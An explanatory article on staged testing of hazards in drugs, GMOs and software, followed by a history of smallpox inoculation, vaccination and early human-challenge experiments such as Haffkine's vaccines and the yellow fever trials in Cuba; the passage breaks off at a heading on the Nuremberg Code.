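# Staged testing of new hazards: why small groups go first, and how the practice developed

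## What staged testing is

Staged testing is the practice of exposing a small group to something new and possibly harmful, watching that group for harm, and enlarging it only after reviewing the results. Drug developers work this way when they first give a compound to people. Biotechnology companies do the same when they want to grow modified plants or release modified insects outdoors, and software companies do it when they send a new version to a few per cent of their users before the rest.

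The procedure for staged testing varies much less between fields than the terms used to describe it. The most compact statement of it is in European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which are living things whose DNA has been altered with laboratory techniques. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) calls for developers to proceed "step by step". They should gradually enlarge the release and reduce containment, meaning the physical, biological or legal barriers that keep a hazard within the test. They may take each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones, for human health and the environment, supports it.

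### Exposure, stages, gates and stopping rules

*Exposure* is the number of people, places or machines that the new thing can harm at a given time. (Pharmacologists also use the word for the amount of a drug that reaches the blood.) Limiting exposure limits the damage. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, gives the example of a faulty software version that fails on 20% of requests. If the engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail while they discover the fault, compared with 20% if they install it everywhere.

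A *stage* is one step of the testing, with a fixed group and a fixed period of observation. The *step ratio* is the size of a stage divided by the size of the one before, so going from 50 people to 300 is a step ratio of six. In American drug regulation, the large steps are called phases. Under the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, a section of the federal regulations, phase 1 generally includes 20 to 80 people, phase 2 usually no more than several hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The phases may overlap, so they are less separate than they sound, and much of the actual staging happens within phase 1.

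The usual method there is *dose escalation*, in which investigators give increasing doses to successive small groups, called cohorts, with a review before each increase. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the first trials of a drug in humans, adds a step within each cohort called *sentinel dosing*. One person normally receives the drug first, and the investigators observe that person before they treat the others. If the trial uses a placebo, an inactive dummy, a second person can take it at the same time as the first person takes the drug.

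A *gate* is the decision, made between two stages, to go on, change the plan or stop. A scheduled pause counts as a gate only if somebody reviews the results and is free to refuse to continue. The European Medicines Agency wants investigators to treat each cohort and review its data, along with the data from all earlier cohorts, before treating the next. A trial plan may allow for a longer review if something unusual turns up, but shortening the review before a dose increase always requires a formal amendment. In software the gate can be automatic. Google describes a system that compares the error rates of the new and old versions. If the rates are similar, the release proceeds. If they differ too much, the system halts the release and restores the old version, or alerts an engineer.

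A *stopping rule* is a condition that the testers write down in advance and that ends or pauses the exposure as soon as it is met. Unlike a gate, it can take effect in the middle of a stage. For trials in healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency requires at minimum that dosing stop at once if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same cohort have severe ones. ("Serious" in drug regulation refers to outcomes such as death or a hospital stay, and "severe" refers to intensity, so a severe headache need not be serious.) Once a rule against further dose escalation has taken effect, the investigators may not try the same dose on a new cohort to see whether the result was a fluke. Testers set the rule beforehand because, by the time the first bad result arrives, they have money and a schedule at stake and can easily find a reason not to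 count it.

### Laboratory tests and randomised trials

Laboratory and animal tests come earlier, before anyone is at risk. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for responsible experiments with new technology. The first is that developers exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks before they introduce the technology into society.

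Staged testing helps find out what those other methods leave unknown. A drug may bind less tightly to its target in an animal than in a person. The target may be in different tissues, or the cells may respond differently once the drug has bound. The European Medicines Agency adds that drugs highly specific to humans are harder to judge from non-clinical tests, though they are not always more dangerous. Google reports a similar gap in software, where the test environment never quite matches the live service and the tests probably miss some situations.

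"Phase 1" can mean different things in different fields. In the World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), it is contained work indoors, whereas phase 1 of a drug trial already involves human subjects.

A randomised comparison is a different method, in which investigators assign people by lot to one treatment or another and compare what happens to them. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, call this the best way to minimise bias, and it lets investigators infer that the treatment caused the difference. The aim is usually to find out whether a treatment works, and the trial can be any size. RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments that ran mainly in British hospitals, had randomised more than 48,000 patients by April 2023. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials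 in clinical research*, review trials with a single patient, who switches back and forth between two treatments in a randomised design.

Neither a trial's size nor its use of a control group determines whether it is staged. A trial could randomise thousands of people in its first week with no gate, and a dose escalation can be staged without a control group. Testers often combine staging with a control group, as when one sentinel gets the drug and another gets placebo. Google's engineers also compare the small part of the service that gets a change (the "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas) with the rest, because error rates can move for reasons unrelated to the new version.

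### An example

Suppose an agent harms one person in ten, and nobody knows this yet. A company that gave it to 100,000 people at once would harm about 10,000 of them.

Suppose instead that the company gives it to ten people first. Each has a 0.9 chance of being unharmed, so the chance that all ten are unharmed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that the company sees at least one person harmed. With thirty people, the chance is 96%.

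The company can also test the two groups in sequence, ten people and then thirty others, and abandon the agent at the next gate if anyone is harmed. The agent passes both gates only if all forty people are unharmed, which happens about 1.5% of the time. On average, about 150 people are harmed instead of 10,000. About two of those are in the test groups, and the rest are harmed in the 1.5% of cases where the agent passes and is released to everyone else.

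This assumes that people react independently of one another, that the harm appears before the gate, and that someone recognises it. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real test.

### Two reasons for starting small

Testing starts with a small group to limit the harm if what is being tested turns out to be dangerous, and to learn something before deciding about everybody else. Writers on the subject tend to give both reasons together. The European Medicines Agency wants trials that gain as much knowledge as possible "without exposing excessive numbers of subjects", and van de Poel asks for "consciously scaling up to avoid large-scale harm and to improve learning".

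Limiting exposure and learning from the results can each happen without the other. A company that launches a product in one small town, then expands on a fixed timetable whatever happens there, limits its losses for a few weeks but learns nothing that it will use. Google describes the opposite case, in which engineers replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after. They may detect a fault faster than they would with a small canary, but every user is exposed to it in the meantime.

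The two reasons also conflict over how large the first group should be, since keeping it as small as possible limits the loss but a larger group teaches the testers more. In the example above, a first group of ten misses the danger about one time in three and harms one person on average, while a first group of thirty misses it about one time in 24 and harms three. Testers usually compromise by using a series of growing stages. Google recommends a small first stage, when engineers know nothing about how the new version behaves, to look for obvious signs of trouble such as crashes and failed requests. It then recommends a larger stage to give them more confidence about the effects of the change. How much larger that stage should be depends mainly on how rare a harm the testers want to rule out.

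### When the first group is willing

The arithmetic is the same whether or not people know they are in a test, but consent changes who bears the risk. If the first ten people know what the testers know and have agreed to take part, any early harm falls on people who accepted that risk. The wider public, who have not agreed to it, are not exposed until the earlier stages have been passed. Consent normally includes a right to leave, so each person can end their own participation. It probably has a practical benefit too, since willing subjects have more reason to return for examinations and report their symptoms.

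Consent does not make the agent safer, though. Volunteers select themselves, so they may be healthier or bolder than the people who get the product later. A person's willingness to take part also does not show that it was fair to ask them.

Individual consent also fails when the risk is collective, since an explosion at a chemical plant can harm neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Van de Poel points out that testers often cannot identify everyone a new technology might affect, and that even if they could, asking each person would give each a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. Sometimes people cannot give informed consent because nobody yet knows what the risks are. He proposes instead that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. Because a majority might still sacrifice a few people for the common good, he adds that people in the experiment should have a say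 in how it runs, should be able to withdraw, and should not bear the hazards while others get the benefits.

The World Health Organization makes a similar distinction for mosquito trials. People who give clinical samples or personal data must, with some exceptions, consent individually. People who only live in or near the trial site take part in a collective process meant to reach agreement on whether the research should go ahead. They probably couldn't withdraw without moving away.

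### Five conditions

Staged testing protects the wider population only if five conditions hold. Testers often can't tell that a condition has failed when they decide whether to move to the next stage. If the harm is too rare or too slow to appear during the test, they see no harm, just as they would with a safe product.

1. The harm can appear at small scale. An agent that injures one person in 10,000 has about a 0.3% chance of injuring anyone in a group of thirty, and some harms need large numbers before they exist at all, such as the software faults that, according to Google, typically appear only under heavy load.

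2. The harm appears before the next stage begins. The time between exposure and the appearance of the harm is the *latency*, and a gate that opens on 48 hours of data cannot catch a reaction on day seven. The European Medicines Agency uses these very figures to explain why each review should take in all the earlier cohorts: the late reaction can then at least count at the following gate. That helps with a latency of days, and hardly at all with one of years.

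3. The test group and the tested product resemble what comes later. Healthy volunteers may react differently from patients, and a manufacturer may change the process between the first batch and the commercial one. For the same reason the European Parliament and Council want field tests of a GMO, before it goes on sale, in ecosystems that its use could affect.

4. The testers can stop the exposure and keep it within the test. A slow infusion is better in this respect than a single rapid injection, because the doctor can turn it off halfway. A *self-spreading hazard*, one that multiplies or passes on by itself so that its final reach does not depend on how much the testers released, may not allow it at all. Some modified mosquitoes carry a gene drive, a mechanism that passes a gene to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would. Where the drive is meant to spread widely and persist, the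 World Health Organization concedes that separate phases may be impossible once the work leaves the laboratory.

5. Someone looks for the harm and acts on it. In the software example, an engineer who watches the error rate of the whole service sees 1%, which may pass for ordinary noise, while an engineer who separates the new version from the old sees 20%. The looking also has to go on after general release, when rare effects first become visible. This is *post-release monitoring*, and the European Parliament and Council make a plan for it compulsory for GMOs on the market, covering delayed and unforeseen effects as well as immediate ones. Whoever does the looking needs the authority to halt the release, or someone within reach who has it.

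## Smallpox inoculation, 1721–1800

Smallpox killed roughly one in six people who caught it in eighteenth-century England and left many survivors scarred or blind. Those who recovered were almost always immune for life, and inoculation made use of this immunity. An operator took fluid from the pustules of someone with a mild case, put it into a shallow cut in the arm or leg of a person who had never had the disease, and waited for another mild case to develop. Historians also call the practice variolation, to distinguish it from vaccination, which came later and uses a different virus.

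People in the Ottoman Empire, China and parts of Africa had inoculated for generations before anyone in London tried it. In letters to the Royal Society, printed in 1714 and 1716, two physicians in Turkey described the method and reported almost constant success. The historian Anita Guerrini, in *Smallpox in the archives*, observes that the 1714 account was optimistic about a procedure that doctors barely understood. Nobody could explain why smallpox was usually milder when it entered through the skin, or why there were exceptions.

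Inoculation was therefore a gamble, because it gave patients real smallpox immediately, when they might otherwise have caught it years later or never. The operator could not reverse the infection or control its severity. Inoculated patients could also infect other people, which the first operators in England did not expect.

### From Lady Mary's children to the princesses

Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the British ambassador in Constantinople, had survived smallpox and lost a brother to it. In March 1718 she had her young son inoculated there. The embassy surgeon, Charles Maitland, describes the operation in *Mr. Maitland's Account of Inoculating the Small Pox* (1722). An old Greek woman inoculated one arm with a blunt and rusty needle. Maitland pitied the boy's cries and inoculated the other with his own instrument.

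In April 1721, back in London, Lady Mary asked Maitland to inoculate her daughter. He wanted two physicians present, both for the child's safety and for the credibility of the practice. Lady Mary refused at first, but three physicians eventually visited and saw the girl playing while she still had the pustules. One of them had already lost children to smallpox, and in May he had Maitland inoculate his only remaining son. So the first people Maitland inoculated in London were the children of well-off parents who believed in the method.

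Maitland next inoculated prisoners. Sir Hans Sloane, a physician to the royal family, recalls in *An Account of Inoculation*, written in 1736, that one of the daughters of Caroline, Princess of Wales, had nearly died of smallpox. Caroline wanted to protect her other children, so she begged for six condemned criminals who had not had the disease to be spared so that she could try inoculation on them. Maitland at first declined to operate, but he agreed after Sloane consulted a doctor who had worked in Turkey and who said that not one in 800 had died of inoculation there.

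On 9 August 1721, in front of several physicians and surgeons, Maitland inoculated three women and three men in Newgate, a London prison, through cuts in both arms and the right leg. The prisoners were aged 19 to 36. After three days the cuts looked less inflamed than they should have. He suspected that the smallpox matter, which was at least 15 hours old, had lost its strength, so he inoculated five of the prisoners again with fresh matter. He had none left for the sixth, Richard Evans, who had already had smallpox in prison the previous September and showed no reaction. The other five had mild cases. The worst affected, John Alcock, had about 60 pustules. All six went home on 6 September. Five recoveries were very little evidence about the risk of death, since all five would survive about 90% of the time even if the procedure killed one person in fifty.

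Sceptics also said that the prisoners had only had chickenpox or something like it, and so would not be immune. To answer them, Sloane and another royal physician paid for one of the prisoners, 19-year-old Elizabeth Harrison, to go to Hertford, where smallpox was spreading. Maitland had her nurse a servant with the disease, and then sleep every night in the same bed as a sick ten-year-old boy. She did this for six weeks and stayed well.

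Weinreich (2019), in *Unaccountable Subjects*, found archival evidence that the six had received pardons on condition of transportation, meaning forced removal to the American colonies. The alternative to inoculation was therefore probably exile, although the usual account says the experiment saved them from the gallows. Exile was still a serious threat. Carrell (2014), in *New Light on the Newgate Six*, notes that one of the women, Mary North, had been sentenced to death for returning illegally from an earlier transportation. But prisoners who expected to live could more easily refuse, so the physicians depended more on their cooperation. Weinreich argues that the physicians had to allow the six some autonomy and struggled to manage them. Maitland's journal records, for example, that Alcock opened his pustules with a pin, which made them crust over sooner, and that North washed in cold water,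 which Maitland blamed for her violent colic.

Caroline then obtained half a dozen charity children from the parish of St James's for a further trial. Early in 1722 Maitland was still complaining that it had been obstructed. The children were probably a better guide than the prisoners to how inoculation would affect the young princesses. Five had mild smallpox. The sixth had already had the disease and, Sloane says, had hidden it to get the reward. Evans, one of the prisoners, had had a similar reason to keep quiet about having had smallpox. The inducement had therefore brought someone who was already immune into each group, so the two trials together tested only ten of their twelve subjects.

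After these trials and several in private families, Caroline asked Sloane whether she should have her daughters inoculated. He told her that the method seemed to work but he could not be certain of the consequences, and he would not advise trying it on "patients of such importance to the public". She asked whether he would dissuade her. He said no, and she decided to go ahead. George I, the girls' grandfather, heard the same warning about unforeseen accidents and replied that people had also died from bleeding and ordinary medicines. The operators inoculated two of the princesses in April 1722, and both recovered.

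### Boston and Halifax

A smallpox epidemic reached Boston, Massachusetts, in May 1721. The minister Cotton Mather had learned about inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave, who had been inoculated as a child. Mather persuaded the physician Zabdiel Boylston to try it, and Boylston began that summer, before the Newgate experiment, with his own child and a Black servant. By the end of the epidemic, 282 people in and around Boston had been inoculated, and six of them (about 2%) had died. Of the 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally, 844 (about 15%) died. These are Boylston's figures, as given in the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox*. Other writers give slightly different totals but the same numbers of deaths.

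The physician Thomas Nettleton began inoculating patients who asked for it in Halifax, Yorkshire, in December 1721, after he read in the newspapers that the London experiment had succeeded. He realized that his results meant little unless he knew how many people died of ordinary smallpox in the same district, so he counted them. In *A Letter from the Same Learned and Ingenious Gentleman* (June 1722), he reported 43 deaths among 276 cases in Halifax, 38 among 177 in Rochdale and 189 among 792 in Leeds, a total of 270 deaths among 1,245 cases, or nearly 22%. By then he had inoculated about 55 people and counted no deaths among them.

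That count omits one child, whom Nettleton had described two months earlier in *A Letter from Dr. Nettleton, Physician at Halifax in Yorkshire*. A boy in the Symson family was dying of smallpox, and his parents begged Nettleton to save their other three children. He inoculated all three the day before the boy died, and warned the parents that he could promise nothing if they had already caught it. One girl fell ill on the second day and died on the seventh. In his other patients the fever had started on about the seventh day, so he concluded that her brother had infected her before the operation. The timing made this a sensible argument, and he published the details and invited readers to disagree, but he was judging the safety of his own operation.

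### Counting the deaths

In January 1723, James Jurin, a physician with mathematical training and the secretary of the Royal Society, presented *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotes-Worth*, which listed 182 people inoculated in England. Opponents of inoculation said that it had killed two of them, and supporters blamed other causes. Jurin counted both deaths against inoculation "to avoid dispute", which made the risk one in 91. He did the same with the early reports from Boston, counting five deaths in 300, or one in 60, although Mather had attributed the deaths there to other illnesses and accidents.

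Jurin counted every death after inoculation as a death from inoculation, whatever the operator or the family thought had caused it. This probably made the procedure look more dangerous than it was. But if inoculation still appeared much safer than smallpox, nobody could attribute the result to generous judgements by people with reputations to protect. He also recorded only deaths, because doctors could disagree about whether a case had been mild. According to the James Lind Library's *James Jurin*, he published details of the doubtful cases in later reports and showed how the risk changed with the number of them that a reader attributed to inoculation.

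The rule could be applied only to cases that Jurin knew about. His list credits Nettleton with 61 patients, the total without the Symson girl. Including her would have changed the count from two deaths among 182 people to three among 183, and raised the risk from one in 91 to one in 61.

Jurin then advertised for more cases and received over 120 letters. He asked his correspondents to report everyone they had inoculated, so that they would not report only the good results. The James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical testing, gives his totals as 9 deaths among 440 successful inoculations and 2,351 deaths among 14,559 natural smallpox cases.

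| Count | Deaths from natural smallpox | Deaths after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Nettleton, June 1722 | 270 of 1,245 (22%) | 0 of about 55, leaving out the Symson girl |
| Boylston, Boston epidemic of 1721 | 844 of 5,759 (15%) | 6 of 282 (2%) |
| Jurin, from his correspondents' letters | 2,351 of 14,559 (16%) | 9 of 440 (2%) |

Isaac Massey, the apothecary at Christ's Hospital in London, objected to comparing deaths from inoculation with deaths from natural smallpox because the two groups of patients were not alike. People who chose inoculation were usually healthy and had a doctor watching over them. Many of those who died of natural smallpox had already been ill or had nobody to look after them. Massey thought that with equal care no more than one in forty would die, and that a fair comparison required the patients' circumstances to be "as near as may be on a Par".

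He was right about the method. If his figure of one in forty had also been correct, inoculation would have had almost no advantage over ordinary smallpox, but the evidence of the time makes that figure hard to believe. Nettleton later published counts from eleven towns and districts in *Part of a Letter from Dr. Nettleton, Physician at Halifax* (December 1722), and in every one more than one in ten of the sick had died. The operators in Boston had also been much less selective than the English ones. They inoculated weak people as well as strong, from one year old to seventy, and some pregnant women, yet about 2% died. Better health and nursing may explain some of the gap between 2% and 16%, but probably not most of it.

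In 1767, William Watson, physician to the Foundling Hospital in London, became the first to run the kind of comparison that Massey had asked for. He wanted to know whether the mercury that doctors gave before inoculation did any good. According to the James Lind Library, he divided 31 children into three groups, gave them the same food, clothes and dormitories, inoculated them with the same matter, and gave one group no medicine. He then had the attendants count each child's pustules, and concluded that mercury had no benefit beyond that of a mild laxative.

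Nettleton judged the deaths from inoculation by what he called "the Merchant's Logick". When an inoculated patient died, he wrote to Jurin, one should draw up an account of profit and loss and see on which side the balance lay. By this reasoning, the death should be weighed against the deaths that inoculation prevents. Jurin's first paper provided the figures for such an account. He estimated that two in seventeen of all people who lived past infancy would eventually die of smallpox. The estimate included people who never caught the disease, so a parent could not object that a child might escape it. Out of 1,000 people who lived past infancy, about 118 would die of smallpox. Inoculating all of them would kill about 11 at Jurin's first rate, or about 20 at his later one.

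The account did not show who bore the harm. A couple named Brooksbank had their four young children inoculated in 1721 because smallpox was in the neighbourhood, and the youngest, aged fifteen months, died. Guerrini quotes their letter, in which they say they are easy in their minds because they did their duty in a time of common danger. They had at least chosen the risk for their own family. The account also left out anyone who caught smallpox from an inoculated patient.

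### The danger to bystanders

On 2 October 1721, less than a month after the prisoners went home, Maitland inoculated Mary Batt, a girl of two and a half who lived near Hertford. She had about twenty pustules and played happily through most of the illness. Six of the family's servants, who had been hugging her, then came down with natural smallpox at the same time, and one maid died. Maitland admitted he had never suspected that the girl could infect anyone. Later that month he inoculated two brothers in Hertford, and their baby brother caught smallpox and recovered.

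Inoculated smallpox could spread to other people, so the number of people Maitland inoculated did not limit the number he exposed. He had not seen this risk in the Newgate trial, because the prisoners were in custody and the people around them may well have been immune already.

Maitland first used the outbreak as evidence that inoculation gave people real smallpox, which critics had denied. Six servants had caught the disease from an inoculated child, and he printed a certificate from the girl's mother saying that they had been in contact with no other infected person or family. When people in Hertford later blamed him for spreading smallpox through the town, he pointed out that it had been common in the area for months. Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, consider the source of the servants' infection a moot point because of the epidemic. *On the Quality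 Inherent in the Inoculated Small-Pox of Propagating the Disease*, an 1811 letter to a medical journal, makes the better case against Maitland, citing the mother's certificate and the fact that all six fell ill together.

Jurin's counts could not show this kind of harm, because the maid had not been inoculated. If his figures included her at all, they counted her as a death from natural smallpox, which made inoculation look better by comparison. It would not have taken many such cases to change the balance. At Jurin's later rates, inoculating 100 people kills about two. If those 100 infect thirteen others who would otherwise have escaped smallpox, about two more die. During an epidemic, most of the thirteen might have caught it anyway, so the danger was greatest where there was no smallpox.

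The New England colonies kept smallpox out with strict laws, so they had the most to lose if inoculated patients spread it. The physician Benjamin Gale describes Connecticut's experience in *Historical Memoirs, Relating to the Practice of Inoculation for the Small Pox* (1765). The legislature allowed towns to open inoculation hospitals, but it left the rules to local overseers and set no penalty for patients who left early. Some left while still contagious, and several of the people they infected died. The legislature then banned inoculation. Residents who went to another colony for it had to stay away for twenty days after leaving the hospital or pay a fine of twenty pounds. Anyone who still brought the infection home owed the victims three times their losses. Gale thought the ban went too far, and wanted a well-regulated hospital in each colony, or inoculation on small islands off the coast.

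Doctors in England came to recommend that inoculated people stay isolated while they had pustules, which was difficult for poor families in crowded cities. In 1776 Thomas Dimsdale, physician to the Empress of Russia, warned that a scheme to inoculate the London poor in their own homes would endanger the community. He published a plan for the general inoculation of the poor in London and other large towns. If everyone in a town who can catch smallpox is inoculated together, few people remain for them to infect. This is close to the opposite of staged testing, because treating a few people at a time with a contagious procedure could put more bystanders at risk than treating a whole town at once.

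### How much of it was planned

Modern writers often describe the events of 1721 and 1722 as an early clinical trial. Weiss and Esparza see them as a "step by step inquiry from safety to efficacy". An ethics text, *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, says that the doctors deliberately exposed the prisoners and children to smallpox, and treated the royal family after none of these subjects caught it. Maitland and Sloane describe deliberate exposure only for Elizabeth Harrison.

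Part of the sequence was certainly deliberate. According to Sloane, Caroline asked for the prisoners in order to protect her children, then arranged the trial on charity children, and asked for his opinion only after seeing the results. This was a real decision point, because she could have refused to go on. But there is no sign that anyone decided in advance how many deaths at Newgate would have been too many to continue.

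The sequence went from six prisoners to six charity children to two princesses, so the people at risk became more important but the groups did not get larger. The sequence did not protect the public either. Maitland was inoculating private patients in and around Hertford and London months before the charity children were inoculated, and he continued after the maid's death. Boylston and Nettleton went ahead on their own judgement. Caroline used the earlier trials to limit the risk to her own daughters, and the other inoculations look like part of a programme only in hindsight.

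Inoculation then spread slowly, though no one was holding it back for further review. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* puts the total for Great Britain at 857 people between 1721 and 1727, and only 37 in 1728, so the flood of inoculations that Guerrini describes after the royal example was small. Two deaths soon after the princesses' recovery had set off a fierce public argument, and many people thought the practice was dangerous or sinful.

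### Jenner and vaccination

Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, found a way to avoid both the deaths and the contagion. Dairy workers sometimes caught cowpox, a mild disease, from the cows they milked, and Jenner collected cases of people who had caught it and later resisted smallpox. On 14 May 1796 he inoculated an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, with cowpox. Six weeks later he inoculated Phipps with smallpox, and the boy did not develop the disease.

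Weiss and Esparza point out that smallpox inoculation was the standard protection at the time, so Phipps faced a risk that many English children took anyway, though it sounds reckless now. The result from one boy was weak evidence. Inoculation also failed in people who had already had smallpox, as with Evans, and it could fail when the matter was too old. Nettleton once inoculated a boy with matter from withered pustules, and the boy showed no reaction but caught smallpox a month later. Six weeks was also too short to show how long the protection would last.

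Jenner sent a paper to the Royal Society, but its president, Sir Joseph Banks, refused it after consulting two reviewers. Jenner's biographer Richard Fisher suggests that the reason was the small amount of experimental proof. The refusal worked somewhat like a requirement for more evidence, although the Society had no power to stop Jenner from treating anyone. He had to wait two years for new cases of cowpox, then inoculated more people and published the results privately in 1798.

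After that, vaccination spread much faster than inoculation had. In 1800 Benjamin Waterhouse, a professor of medicine at Harvard, received threads soaked in cowpox matter from England. He vaccinated his own children and then tested them with smallpox, which they resisted. The nearby town of Milton vaccinated 337 people in 1809 and tested twelve of them the same way, and none was infected. France took up vaccination more quickly than England, where many inoculators opposed it because they made good money from inoculation. Both practices continued until 1840, when Parliament outlawed inoculation with smallpox.

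## Who takes the first risk, 1890s–1970s

Prisoners in Newgate, rather than the physicians, took the first risk in the royal smallpox trial of 1721. By the 1890s some bacteriologists were starting with themselves. An investigator who does this understands the danger as well as anyone can and has not been pressed into it. *History of Human Challenge Studies* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020), a history of deliberately infecting people for research, suggests that self-experimentation may be ethically better than recruiting others under very uncertain conditions. It also describes two scientists who infected themselves with cholera bacteria in 1892. Only one developed the disease, which shows how little a test on one person can prove.

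### Haffkine's vaccines

Waldemar Haffkine, a bacteriologist from Odessa, developed a cholera vaccine at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that used two injections of live bacteria, first a weakened strain and then a strengthened one. According to Hawgood (2007), in *Waldemar Mordecai Haffkine, CIE (1860–1930)*, he reported on 9 July 1892 that it protected guinea pigs and a week later that it protected rabbits and pigeons, and he tried it on himself before the end of the month. *Inoculation against Cholera*, a notice from that October, reports that he took a larger dose than he had given the animals and had a headache, a slight fever and some pain. Six days later he took the second injection. He then vaccinated three Russian friends and a few other volunteers. By the time he left for India, the total was about sixty people, whom he described as "mostly medical and scientific men" (quoted in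 Paget, 1904, *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals*).

*Cholera Inoculation*, an editorial of September 1892, acknowledged that these enthusiasts were all alive and well, but asked whether they were protected against cholera. Nobody could tell, because a self-test of this kind can detect only harm that is common and appears soon. If the vaccine had caused a dangerous reaction in one person in a hundred, a test on sixty people would have missed it about 55% of the time.

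The British government let Haffkine work in India on condition that every inoculation was voluntary. By the end of 1893 he had vaccinated about 10,000 soldiers and officers, a step ratio of more than 160. He had learned nothing about whether the vaccine protected them, because there was no cholera in Upper India that year. He made the first useful comparison in Calcutta, where he vaccinated some members of households and left others unvaccinated. Between March 1894 and August 1895, in the houses where cholera appeared, 45 of 335 unvaccinated people caught it, compared with 4 of 181 vaccinated people.

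Plague reached Bombay in 1896, and the government asked Haffkine for a vaccine against that too. This one contained bacteria killed by heat. On 10 January 1897 he had himself injected with 10 cubic centimetres, more than three times the dose he planned for the public, and was feverish for about two days. Doctors at the city's medical college were vaccinated next. In a lecture quoted by Paget, Haffkine later said that the example of Bombay's leading physicians had encouraged thousands of others to come forward.

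The first trial of Haffkine's plague vaccine in an outbreak took place in Byculla jail, in Bombay, on 30 January. According to Hawgood, 154 prisoners volunteered and 191 did not. Three men in each group died that day. Over the next six days, six more unvaccinated men died, but no more vaccinated men did. A later review, *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present*, counts two cases of plague among 147 vaccinated men and 12 among 172 others. It calculates that chance alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. Its count leaves out three men who already had plague when Haffkine injected them, which is reasonable for judging whether the vaccine prevents infection. But the prisoners had chosen their own groups, and the volunteers may have been healthier to begin with. Within three months, more than 11,000 people in the infected areas had received the vaccine.

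Nineteen people in Mulkowal, a village in Punjab, died of tetanus in 1902 after receiving contaminated plague vaccine. Officials blamed Haffkine, unjustly in Hawgood's view, and did not clear him until 1907. When he injected himself in 1897, he was testing the vaccine's recipe, so he could not have detected a fault in a later batch.

### Yellow fever in Cuba

In 1897 Giuseppe Sanarelli, an Italian physician working in Uruguay, injected five hospital patients with a bacterium that he believed caused yellow fever. Three of them died, and the patients may not have known what he was doing. The physician William Osler called it criminal to inject someone in this way without their permission. Three years later the US Army sent a four-man board to Cuba under Major Walter Reed to investigate the disease. The board found no sign that Sanarelli's bacterium was responsible and turned to the theory of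 a Cuban doctor, Carlos Finlay, that mosquitoes carried yellow fever. Nobody then knew of an animal that could catch the disease, so the board needed human subjects to test the theory.

Three of the commission's four members (Reed, James Carroll and Jesse Lazear) agreed to experiment on themselves, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *The U.S. Army Yellow Fever Commission in Cuba*. The fourth, Aristides Agramonte, had been immune since childhood. Reed went back to Washington before the experiments began.

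Between 11 and 25 August 1900 the board let mosquitoes bite volunteers nine times, and nobody fell ill. On 27 August Lazear let a mosquito bite Carroll, and on 31 August he let several bite a soldier, William Dean. Both men caught yellow fever and recovered. Lazear fell ill on 18 September and died on the 25th.

Lazear's colleagues reported that a stray mosquito settled on his hand in a hospital ward on 13 September, and that he let it feed because an earlier experimental bite, on 16 August, had done him no harm. Pierce and Writer reprint this account in *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever*. The library considers it almost certain that he infected himself on purpose. If the published account is right, he relied on a test that could not have worked. The August mosquito had bitten a patient on the fifth day of illness, ten days before it bit Lazear. The board later found that mosquitoes seem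 to pick up the infection only in a patient's first three days of illness, and that they cannot pass it on for at least 11 days after that.

Reed, who was 49 and shocked by the death, decided not to expose himself. On 20 November he opened a quarantined station named Camp Lazear, and from then on other people took the risk. Several Americans had volunteered, but Agramonte recalls that they all later preferred another experiment, in which men slept among the soiled bedding of yellow fever patients. (Seven men did this for twenty nights each, and none caught the disease.) Agramonte therefore went to the immigration station in Havana and hired newly arrived Spaniards as labourers. They picked up stones in the camp and ate well while he asked about their health and families. He ruled out anyone who was under age, had dependants or had lived in the tropics, and only then told the rest about the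 experiment.

One of them, Antonio Benigno, signed a contract on 26 November 1900 that still survives. In it, he declared that he was over 25 and acted of his own free will. He accepted that yellow fever would endanger his life "to a certain extent", but stated that since he could not possibly avoid catching it in Cuba, he preferred to catch it where he would get the best care. He would receive $100 in gold at the end of the experiments and another $100 if he fell ill. If he died, the board would pay the $200 to a person of his choice. If he left the camp early, he would lose all the money. Jamrozik and Selgelid estimate that $100 was worth more than $3,000 in 2019 money.

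This was far more than Sanarelli had offered his patients, and historians often treat it as a model for informed consent. But the board's figures show that the written consent exaggerated the danger of staying out of the experiment. The nearby army post had about 1,400 residents, nearly all without immunity, and 16 cases between May and mid-October, including Carroll, Dean and Lazear. An immigrant in the city probably faced a much higher risk, but not certain infection. Agramonte remarks that nobody mentioned funeral expenses, and that the written consent lessened the board's moral responsibility "to a certain extent".

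Four men fell ill within about a week in December. Several of the remaining Spaniards then gave up their money and left, so they were at least free to go. In all, the board gave 14 people yellow fever through mosquito bites and injections of blood, and all of them recovered. The result was partly luck. If the disease killed one in ten such patients, all 14 would still recover about 23% of the time.

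In 1901 the Havana health authorities infected volunteers, hoping that a mild case would make them immune. Chaves-Carballo (2013), in *Clara Maass, Yellow Fever and Human Experimentation*, records that Maass, a 25-year-old American nurse, died on 24 August and that two Spanish immigrants also died. The experiments ended after a public outcry. A British editorial that October, *The Yellow Fever Experiments in Havanna* (1901), accepted that people might take a risk to protect themselves, but objected to infecting them merely to study how the disease spreads.

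### The Nuremberg Code

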